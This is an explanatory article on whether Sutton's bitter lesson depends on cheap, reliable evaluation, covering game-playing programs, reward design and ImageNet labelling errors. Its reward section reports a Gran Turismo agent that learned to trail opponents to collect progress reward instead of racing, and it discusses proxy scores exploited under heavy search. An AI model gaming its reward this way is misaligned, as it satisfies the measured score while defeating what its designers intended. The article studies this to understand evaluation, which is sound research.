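# Verifiable rewards as a precondition for the success of general AI methods

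## The bitter lesson and the condition it may leave out

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), methods that can use ever more computation have in the long run beaten methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a problem. The name comes from Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. People in the field still cite his essay as history and as advice about what to work on.

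Several writers have since suspected that the lesson depends on a condition Sutton did not state. His examples come from problems where it is fairly easy to tell a good answer from a bad one. A chess program, for instance, can easily play a million games and learn whether it won, lost or drew each one. Nobody can test a million school curricula that way. If computation-heavy methods succeed because checking answers is easy and reliable, the lesson may not carry over to the many problems where checking is difficult and unreliable.

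### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A researcher with a project of a few years treats the available computation as roughly fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in more human knowledge of the task. This works for a while, but once far more computation is available, a simpler method that can use it overtakes the earlier program, whose built-in knowledge now makes the extra computation harder to use. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving in this way. Both are *general methods*, meaning that they improve with more computation and contain little knowledge of the particular task.

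He supports this with four examples. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go some twenty years later, helped by programs playing against themselves and learning a *value function*, an estimate of how good a position is. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, entrants that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computing. Computer vision programs once looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks drop nearly all of that and keep convolution (running the same small filter over every part of an image) and a few assumptions about which changes to an image should make no difference.

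Sutton advises researchers to stop building human discoveries into AI systems, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and to build in only the methods that can make discoveries.

Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that the history is messier than this. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it also judged each one using roughly 8,000 features, many of them the work of chess experts. One was a rule for when to treat a pawn in front of a rook as half transparent. The program used this knowledge to score the positions its search generated, so people supplied much of the standard for choosing among them.

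### The missing score

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton is specific about what to leave out of a system but writes almost nothing about what tells the system that it has done well. He comes closest when he mentions a "value function" in the passage on Go and remarks that good methods must be able to find "good approximations", but he doesn't say by what standard an approximation is good. In Go the question hardly arises, because the rules determine who has won. The gap is more in this essay than in Sutton's thinking, since his *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) had already tied what an AI system can know to what it can check for itself.

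In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Breunig argues that results are easy to check in all four of Sutton's examples. Victory in chess and Go is clear, people can match speech against written text, and they can easily label most of what appears in pictures. He was replying to Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work and had wondered, in One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage Can*, whether the lesson would apply to ordinary organisations. Mollick suggested that any organisation able to "define quality" and supply enough examples might get good results from AI without understanding its own processes. Breunig doubts that many organisations can do this, because most he has met struggle to state their objectives at all, and staff learn to game the metrics they do adopt. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) raised the more general question in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, where he reposted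 Sutton's essay and asked which problems the lesson holds for.

The ICLR Blogposts article *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (large language models, the systems behind chatbots) notes that Sutton's warning about human knowledge concerns what researchers build into a system, which leaves a loophole for knowledge that people put into the training data. Scores can also rely on human knowledge supplied as data. For example, the transcript of a recording is a human judgement that somebody paid for once, and a program can then use it for scoring any number of times.

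In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) looks at where the scores in some famous successes came from. In Go, the program received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every other moment. Even this required choosing a rule set, because traditional Go rules leave a few endings open to dispute. For other games, researchers put into the score the kind of human knowledge that Sutton would keep out of the player. For the team game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers rewarded a weighted mix of game events chosen by people who knew the game. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses, training ran about ten times slower and stalled for a time partway. Sony's researchers, training a program to race in Gran Turismo, at first rewarded progress around the track. They found that a car behind a fast opponent would follow it, collecting reward without risking a crash, so they added a reward for overtaking.

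### How search and learning use a score

Search and learning both run a loop in which a program produces candidates, each candidate gets a score, and the program shifts towards those with high scores. In a simple search, the program keeps the best candidate and discards the rest. In learning, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal settings to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. More computation allows more rounds of the loop or more candidates per round, but this helps only if the scores reflect how good the candidates are.

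Suppose a program produces 1,000 designs for a water pump, and their true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. With a score that tracks quality perfectly, the program can pick the best design, which on average has a quality of about 82, or 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the score is pure noise, the program is picking at random and gets 50 on average, the same as if it had produced only one design.

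For scores between these extremes, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple rule. If quality and score are jointly bell-shaped, with correlation ρ (1 for a perfect score, 0 for noise), then

expected gain = ρ × (expected maximum of *N* draws),

with everything in standard deviations. The reason is that quality splits into a part that the score reflects and an independent part that it does not. Choosing by score raises only the part that the score reflects, and the rest averages out to zero. A score with ρ = 0.5 therefore yields a pump of about 66. To reach 82 with that score, the program would need on the order of ten billion designs in place of 1,000.

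In this model, a poor score only wastes effort. In practice, a score can also favor a bad design if it rewards something other than quality. Suppose the pump score gives credit for a long specification sheet. This may not matter among ten designs, but a million will probably include a useless pump with a sheet long enough to earn a top score.

Reddy M and Karmakar built a toy version of this trap. A hidden program applies four simple operations to a number, such as doubling or squaring, and the task is to find a program that behaves the same way. Running a candidate on eight inputs gives its true score, the fraction of outputs that match. They also fitted a statistical model that scores a candidate using only its length and which operations and pairs of operations occur in it. Without selection, a candidate's true score averaged 0.08. Running 2,048 candidates and choosing the best raised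 this to 0.83. Choosing the best of 2,048 by the statistical model gave a true score of 0.10, down from a peak at around 512 candidates, even though the model's own score for its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

They offer these results as demonstrations of a mechanism. A larger replication contradicted two of their numerical claims, and in it the statistical model's picks levelled off instead of getting worse. The rule also doesn't hold outside its assumptions. In the larger test, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved about a third of what the true check did, while real language models acting as judges, with a correlation of only 0.12, achieved about three quarters of it when choosing among 32 candidates. In every test, however, better judges got more out of the same number of candidates.

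### Verifiers, rewards and proxies

A *reward* is the number that training pushes a system to increase. A *verifier* is a procedure that scores a proposed result without needing a person to judge each one. Examples include the rules of a game, an answer key, a suite of tests for a computer program, and a proof checker, which is software that checks each step of a formal proof. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want, as exam marks do for understanding. These roles can overlap. When a test suite is the verifier for a system that writes software, the pass rate can be both the reward and a proxy for whether the software works.

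*Cheap, reliable evaluation* is scoring that takes few resources per attempt and stays correct when a system searches hard for high scores. The second requirement is easy to underrate, because even a check that rarely errs can pass mostly wrong answers. For example, a check might pass every right answer and only 1 per cent of wrong ones. If one candidate in 1,000 is right, about ten wrong candidates also pass, so a candidate that passes has only about one chance in eleven of being right. Reddy M and Karmakar include soundness, cheapness and robustness under optimisation in their definition of a verifier. Using the word for any automatic check, good or bad, lets one still ask how good a given verifier is.

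The time and money an evaluation takes do not determine how reliable it is. Counting the words in an essay takes almost no time or money and reveals very little about the essay. A large randomised drug trial is one of the most trustworthy kinds of evaluation, but it takes years. A panel of experts predicting the effects of a foreign policy may be both slow and wrong. When evaluation is expensive, the loop can run fewer times, which more money can help fix. But when evaluation is unreliable, each run is less useful, and running the loop more often may make the problem worse.

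A check can also be reliable in only one direction. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Most software tests are of this kind, because a program that passes may still fail on inputs nobody tried.

### A strong form and a weak form

The claim has a strong form, that general methods succeed only where evaluation is easy and reliable, and a weak form, that they succeed sooner and achieve more there. Wei's position in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is closer to the weak form, because he expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks.

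Both forms differ from the truism that all optimisation needs some signal. A program with no score has no basis for preferring one candidate to another. If any signal counts as evaluation, the strong form is true by definition and rules nothing out. The content comes entirely from the words "cheap" and "reliable", and one has to decide whether they apply to a given score before looking at how well the training went. Otherwise it is easy to take a success, find whatever number the training used, and call that number reliable because the training worked.

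The strong form would be refuted by a single general method that does well, on evidence other than the training score, at a task where each score takes a lot of time or money to obtain or where intensive search is known to exploit the score. The weak form is a comparison, so one case cannot refute it. The evidence against it would be a set of fields with similar money, data and effort in which the quality of checking made no difference to progress. Such a set is hard to assemble, partly because researchers prefer problems where they can measure progress, so fields with good checks also tend to get more work. A cleaner test is to train the same model on the same task with a good verifier and with a deliberately degraded one. If the degraded verifier did as well across many models and tasks, the weak form would be doubtful.

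Neither form implies that a good check is enough for general methods to succeed. Multiplication checks a proposed factorisation of a large number almost instantly and without error, yet Nielsen gives integer factorisation as a case where human understanding of algorithms has brought far more progress than faster hardware. This doesn't affect the strong form, which concerns only where successes can occur, but it counts slightly against the weak form. Nielsen also complains that Sutton's "ultimately" comes with no date, so a defender can always reply "not yet". The claim that general methods will never succeed without a good check has the reverse problem, since their failures so far cannot prove it.

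### The source of the objective

The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because an objective differs in kind from the knowledge Sutton wants researchers to leave out. Search and learning can discover how to win at Go, but people chose winning as the goal. Mathewson wants researchers to stop writing reward functions by hand, but he expects rewards to keep coming from human judgement, collected in better ways. Sutton and David Silver have proposed a new generation of agents that learn from their own experience. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to that proposal, argues that researchers do not yet know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. If ability grows with computation while the objective still has to come from people, then a stronger system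 will be better at finding errors in the objective.

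## Board games to 2018: the rules score the result

In "Verification, The Key to AI", Sutton proposed the *verification principle* that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. Where it can't, people have to find and fix the errors, which limits the system's size to what people can keep track of. Sutton's slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head". He was thinking of the large databases of common sense that researchers were then typing in by hand. Such a database might contain the statement that birds have wings, but the program couldn't check whether this was true.

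Game-playing programs were one of his examples of successful checking, though he thought they checked only part of what they knew. A chess program needs to know which move to choose, how good a position is, and what position each move leads to. In 2001 the best chess programs could check only their choice of move. Over the next two decades, programs learned the other two kinds of knowledge, always from games whose results came from the rules.

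### Deep Blue and TD-Gammon

Many early chess programs contained rules for what kind of move to make in each kind of position. As programmers added more rules, the rules interfered with one another and the programs became unreliable. Deep Blue instead searched a huge number of possible continuations and chose a move that led to good positions whatever the opponent did. In Sutton's terms, the search verified the move. But Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it used a scoring function tuned by people to evaluate the positions where its search stopped, and it had no way to test that function.

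*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the evaluation function in Stockfish, a later champion program with a design similar to Deep Blue's. Stockfish measures features of the position, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, then multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the weight on king safety is too low, the search will lead the program into positions where its king is exposed. More computation helps only if the search gets deep enough to find the moves that exploit this.

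The backgammon program TD-Gammon did improve its own scoring function. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, built it around a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a position and puts out an estimate of the final result. It plays both sides, always choosing the move with the best estimate for the side whose turn it is. After each move, training adjusts the weights so that the previous estimate comes closer to the new one:

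change in weights = α (Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub>) × Σ<sub>k=1…t</sub> λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇Y<sub>k</sub>

Here Y<sub>t</sub> is the estimate at move *t*, α is a small step size, and ∇Y<sub>k</sub> is the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate at move *k* fastest. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a correction affects the estimates for earlier positions. When the game ends, the result *z* replaces Y<sub>t+1</sub>. Updates before then only make the network's estimates more consistent with one another, and the final update uses *z* to correct them based on who won.

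The network began with random weights and so played randomly, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. With only the number of checkers on each point as input, it still reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. That matched Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games using features he designed by hand. When he added those features to the new network, it surpassed every earlier backgammon program. A later version, which also looked a little way ahead, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Top players abandoned an opening play they had favoured for 30 years after TD-Gammon's analysis found it inferior. The scoring function had therefore become better than expert judgment in some respects, although the strongest versions still relied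 on some human knowledge.

The rules of chess and Go determine the winner as clearly as those of backgammon, yet learning through self-play took longer to work in both games. Some self-play chess programs came to rival international masters, but they still used handcrafted inputs and could not compete with the best conventional engines. Early self-play Go programs reached only a weak amateur level.

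Tesauro had suspected that backgammon was unusually easy to learn through self-play. The dice lead to varied positions, which keeps a program that plays itself from settling into a narrow set of habits. Checkers also move forward unless an opponent hits them, so even random play eventually produces a winner. In a game without dice, two random players might repeat the same moves forever and never receive a reward. A small change in a backgammon position also tends to change the chance of winning only a little, which makes that chance easier to learn. None of these advantages concerns how well the rules score the result.

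### Self-play in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which skipped that stage. It started from random weights and improved by repeating five steps.

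1. **Network.** The network takes in the board and its recent history. It puts out a probability *p* for each move and a number *v* between −1 and 1, its estimate of the result for the player about to move.
2. **Tree search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, and *U* is a bonus for moves that look promising or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program includes that value in the averages along the path.
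3. **Move.** The share of simulations that went through each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move from these for the first 30 moves of a game, and afterwards plays the most visited one.
4. **Result.** When the game ends, the rules give *z* = +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The program stores every position from the game with its π and its *z*.
5. **Training.** The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its errors:

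loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

The first term pulls the network's estimate of the result towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, which are usually much better because the search has looked ahead. The improved network then guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

### One position worked through

Suppose a position has three sensible moves and the search has run 100 simulations. (The numbers here are invented.) The bonus is *U* = *c* × *p* × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move), with the constant *c* set to 1.

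| Move | Network's *p* | Visits | Average value *Q* | Bonus *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The network rated A highest, but the simulations so far favor B, so the next one goes to B. If the three moves have 160, 1,360 and 80 visits after 1,600 simulations, π is 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05.

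Say the network also put *v* at 0.2 for this position, which means about a 60 per cent chance of winning. The program plays B and eventually wins, so *z* = 1. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is −(0.10 ln 0.50 + 0.85 ln 0.30 + 0.05 ln 0.20), or 1.17, so the loss is 1.81 without the small penalty. If training moves *v* to 0.3 and the probabilities to 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, the loss falls to 1.50.

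If the program had lost the game, the first term would have been (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training would have pushed *v* down instead, even if the position was excellent and the program lost because of mistakes it made 50 moves later. So *z* is an exact score for the game but only a rough one for any single position in it. The errors average out only over many games, which is why it matters so much that playing a game takes almost no resources.

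### What self-play achieved

Silver and colleagues then turned the method into AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They gave draws a score of 0, removed the tricks that relied on the symmetry of a Go board, and used nearly the same settings for all three games. The training runs and 100-game matches from the two papers were as follows.

| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result |
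|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
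| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The short training times are slightly misleading because AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one.

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It needed so few because its learned scoring function directed the search to the most promising lines. In Deep Blue, people had supplied the scoring function.

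Two comparisons in the Go work help show how much the human knowledge was worth. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had handcrafted features. It lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, which had neither. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the final scores of its own games, was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

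AlphaZero's method was general, but each game needed its own training run. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well.

### What the rules supply free of charge

A game's rules give a learning program an undisputed final score. In a companion note to his essay, Sutton (2001) explains why this is rare. A robot with a procedure for getting to the lunchroom needs a separate procedure to tell whether it has arrived, and somebody has to build that too. He suggests that a robot could check its idea of a chair by trying to sit on things and measuring how well that works. This is a reasonable check, but it requires a body and takes time for each chair. A Go program can work out the winner from the final board in a tiny fraction of a second.

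Even in games, the scoring sometimes needs small adjustments. AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp–Taylor Go rules, which give a clear result even if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries, and played its matches under Chinese rules. For AlphaZero, the researchers cut off chess and shogi games that ran too long and counted them as draws.

The rules also provide a simulator. They determine which moves are legal and exactly what each one does, so a program can search through lines of play without a real board. Sutton noted in 2001 that everyday plans lack such a simulator. For example, someone who takes a bagel to a colleague's office does not know whether the colleague will be in.

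The program can also start again any number of times. Tesauro contrasted this with financial trading, where a learner may have only a fixed amount of past data. Losing a game of backgammon does no damage, and the next game starts from the same opening position.

All of these were present in the successes above, so the board games alone can't show how much each contributed. The next program in the series separated one of them from the rest.

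### MuZero: planning without a simulator

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, rule out illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, whose search uses a learned model for all three instead.

One part of the model turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. Another takes a hidden state and an imagined move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third uses a hidden state to predict the move probabilities and the expected result. Training runs the model five moves ahead along a game the program played, then corrects its predictions against the rewards, results and search probabilities from that game. The model only has to predict what matters for choosing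 moves, so the hidden state need not resemble a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, its play kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those it had trained on, as it would have with a perfect simulator. It also learned 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, where planning methods had done poorly, and beat the previous best program in 42 of them. In the Atari games, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

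The real games still ran on the rules, so MuZero worked "without the rules" only in a limited sense. The rules determined which moves it could choose from at the current position, what happened when it made one, and the outcome it received, which was still −1, 0 or +1 in board games and points in Atari games. MuZero could also still restart games without limit, and it used 20 billion frames of play for its main Atari result.

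So a program can reach the highest level even if it has to learn what its moves will do, provided it gets a true score and plenty of attempts. This somewhat supports treating the score as more basic than the simulator. But MuZero had both in training, and the experiment removed the simulator only from planning. It didn't test a perfect simulator with a poor score.

### Montezuma's Revenge

An exact score doesn't help a program that never earns any points. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze full of traps. The player must make a long series of well-timed climbs and jumps to earn the first points, and gets no credit for getting halfway. Researchers call this a *sparse reward*.

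MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, the same as random play, while a human tester scored 4,753. In Ms. Pac-Man, where points come every few steps, it scored 243,401 to the human's 6,952. Schrittwieser and colleagues used the same method for both games, and the console counted the points correctly in both. Two earlier programs that did not plan ahead, R2D2 and Ape-X, scored between 2,000 and 2,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, so learning programs could make some progress in the game.

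The Atari controller allows 18 different actions. If the first reward required ten particular actions in a row, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. In the real game, many routes lead to the reward, which makes it easier to find, but the routes are much longer. Until an attempt reaches the reward, every score is 0. The network soon predicts 0 everywhere, and because that prediction is correct, the scores produce no error for training to reduce.

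Self-play avoids this problem in Go. Every game has a winner, even when both players are terrible, so there is always a win and a loss to learn from. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps winning within reach. Montezuma's Revenge has no opponent to match the player's level. The same difficulty arises in mathematics training when a model never solves a hard problem and so never earns a reward.

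Better exploration got programs past this obstacle, and the main advances came shortly before MuZero, which did not use them. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced random network distillation, which gives the program an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. One network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a set of numbers, and another learns to predict those numbers. The second network's error is small for screens it has seen often and large for new ones, so the error serves as the extra reward. With this reward, a program beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without seeing any human play.

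The following year, Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs, scored much higher, reaching tens of thousands of points. It keeps a record of the places it has reached, goes back to a promising one and explores from there. The first version went back by loading a saved state of the game, so it didn't have to survive the same traps each time. Both methods worked with the same game score that MuZero later failed to earn, and neither made that score more accurate. A novelty bonus keeps the program trying new things until it earns points in the game, but it doesn't measure success, since an unfamiliar room may be a dead end.

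## Speech and image recognition: people supply the right answers

In speech and image recognition, two of Sutton's four examples, people wrote down the right answers in advance and programs used them as an answer key, because no set of rules determines which words are in a recording or what a photograph shows. An answer key covers only the recordings or photographs that someone has already labeled, while the rules of Go cover every possible game.

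### Transcripts and word error rate

In speech recognition, the right answer is a transcript of the recording. The statistical systems that Sutton praises used *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as a sequence of unobserved states (roughly, pieces of speech sounds), each producing acoustic patterns with certain probabilities. Training adjusts these probabilities to make the recordings as likely as possible given their transcripts. Nobody has to write a rule for how a vowel changes before an "r", because the system can learn this from enough transcribed speech.

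The standard test score is the *word error rate*. A program lines up the system's output with the transcript and counts the substituted words (*S*), deleted words (*D*) and inserted words (*I*). With *N* words in the transcript,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the transcript is "the nurse did not give the second dose" and the system returns "the nurse did give a second dose". It has deleted "not" and substituted "a" for "the", so the word error rate is 2/8, or 25 per cent. The two errors count equally, although only the deletion reverses the meaning.

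Transcribers also make mistakes, so whether a machine has matched them depends partly on how carefully they work. In 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had matched professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone calls, both with error rates just under 6 per cent. A year later George Saon and colleagues at IBM had people transcribe the same calls more carefully and measured a human error rate of 5.1 per cent.

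### How ImageNet got its labels

The best-known set of right answers for image recognition is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges sets of synonymous English nouns in a hierarchy. They typed the category names, along with longer variants and translations, into image search engines and collected over 10,000 candidate photographs per category. Only about one search result in ten matched its category, so people had to pick out the correct ones.

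Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, did the sorting. They saw a set of candidate photographs with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the photographs that contained such an object. They often disagreed, especially about narrow categories. Deng and colleagues therefore took a sample of images from each category, collected at least ten votes on each image, and used these to estimate how likely an image was to belong to the category after a given set of votes.

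| Votes so far | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

For the remaining images, they kept asking for votes until the probability passed a threshold. If the threshold were 0.95, two yes votes would be enough for "cat", but three would not be for "Burmese cat". Repeated voting removes individual workers' slips but does little about mistakes that most workers share, because the probabilities come from the workers' consensus.

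From 2010 an annual contest used part of the collection. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe its main task, which had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The organisers kept the test labels secret. A program could name five categories for each image, and its *top-5 error* was the share of images for which none of the five matched the label. Allowing five answers partly accounted for photographs that show several things but have only one label.

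### From a label to a change in the network

An image classifier turns a photograph into a probability for each category. The training loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled category:

loss = −ln p(label)

Suppose a photograph has the label "tabby", and the network gives 0.40 to tabby, 0.35 to tiger cat, 0.15 to Egyptian cat and 0.10 to everything else. The loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of tabby and lower the others, with the strongest push against tiger cat, the most probable wrong answer. If tabby rises to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.51. A network that spread probability evenly over 1,000 categories would have a loss of 6.91.

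If the workers had approved the same photograph as a "tiger cat", the loss would have been 1.05 and training would have pushed the model in the opposite direction. The label is the only information about cats in the formula.

A label also provides more information than a game result. Losing a game of Go doesn't show which move would have won, but a label gives the right answer even if the network had assigned it almost no probability. Training can therefore make progress from the first image, without stalling for lack of reward as MuZero did in Montezuma's Revenge.

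### AlexNet in 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the contest with a network they called SuperVision, now usually known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, which had eight layers and 60 million weights and took in the pixel values of a photograph almost unprocessed. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards and went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times.

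The lowest top-5 errors among systems that used only the contest's own training data were as follows.

| Year | Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |

The Toronto group's best entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, with help from two networks that had first been trained on the wider ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The runner-up, at 26.2 per cent, averaged several classifiers trained on hand-designed features. By 2013 the vast majority of entrants used deep convolutional networks.

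Both leading teams had the contest's labels, so the labels alone can't explain why one did so much better. Both were scored the same way, and the method with less built-in knowledge of vision won, as Sutton would expect.

AlexNet had some built-in knowledge. Its inventors wrote that convolution makes "strong and mostly correct assumptions" about images. They thought such assumptions were necessary because even ImageNet was too small to specify the task. They also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, which works because a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Looking back, they blamed the disappointing results of earlier deep networks on too little computation and too few labelled examples, and called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient".

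### Brooks's objection

That last remark supports an objection that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in *A Better Lesson* (2019), about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. One of his examples is colour constancy, people's ability to see an object's colour as the same in different light. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says people don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red. A large enough training set might teach a network the same thing, but he says that encoding the lesson in labels is "just as much building knowledge in" as programming a colour constancy stage. In his view, the human work has only moved from programming to labelling, and a fair comparison would count the total cost. Anna Rogers makes a related argument about the human text that language models learn from.

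Brooks is right that people did a lot of work. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, has said that nearly 50,000 people worked on it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls such labelling "ghost work", a term coined by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri.

But a label contains different knowledge from a rule. Someone who labels a photograph as a Burmese cat gives the answer without a method for reaching it. A programmer needs the method, and people are very bad at describing how they recognise a cat. This is largely why labels take less work than rules. A labeller only has to recognise the object, while specialists spent years developing hand-designed features, and the 2012 runner-up that used them still had an error rate of 26 per cent. Brooks wants the total cost counted but gives no figures for it, and labelling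 millions of images is also expensive. But the labels can be reused. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and systems with hand-designed features all used the same 2012 set, and researchers still use it in 2026.

Brooks's argument is stronger for decisions about what counts as a right answer. For the 2011 contest, the organisers dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach" because it was hard to mark where the object was in the picture. For 2012, they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and 120 of the 1,000 categories are now breeds of dog. Somebody had to decide that a vision system ought to know 120 breeds of dog, because more computation could not have revealed it.

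When people label the data, programmers no longer have to specify how to recognise a thing, but evaluation still requires someone to specify what counts as one, through the category list, the definitions and the instructions to workers. A mistake in any of these affects every method trained on the labels. For instance, WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with sunlight. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that this definition was lost and ImageNet ended up with two categories for sunglasses.

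### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images and found five wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues got very different results in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) when they relabelled the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for most published comparisons.

| What the new labels show | Images | Share |
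|---|---|---|
| One valid label, and the original is right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid label, and the original is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid labels, but not the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Nothing from the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |

In total, about 12 per cent of the original labels are wrong. The organisers randomly split a single pool of photographs, a third for validation and two thirds for testing, so a difference between the photographs is unlikely to explain the gap. Much of it is probably explained by how the workers answered, since they saw one proposed label and could only confirm or reject it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) repeated this task with other labels as well, and for nearly 40 per cent of images, people accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own.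 A worker shown a kayak labelled "canoe" may well accept the label, and Kisel and colleagues found that all the validation photographs for "canoe" show kayaks.

A single label can also mark a correct answer as wrong. If a photograph shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse but is labelled only "mouse", a network that answers "desk" gets no credit, as *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) noted. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed the mistakes that the best models still made after earlier researchers had added alternative labels. Nearly half were valid answers, according to a summary in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), but about 40 per cent were errors that people could easily see.

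Relabelling doesn't settle every case. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier relabelling studies and found that 57 per cent of the validation images appeared in more than one study. The studies gave identical labels to fewer than three in five of those images, or only 33 per cent of the validation set.

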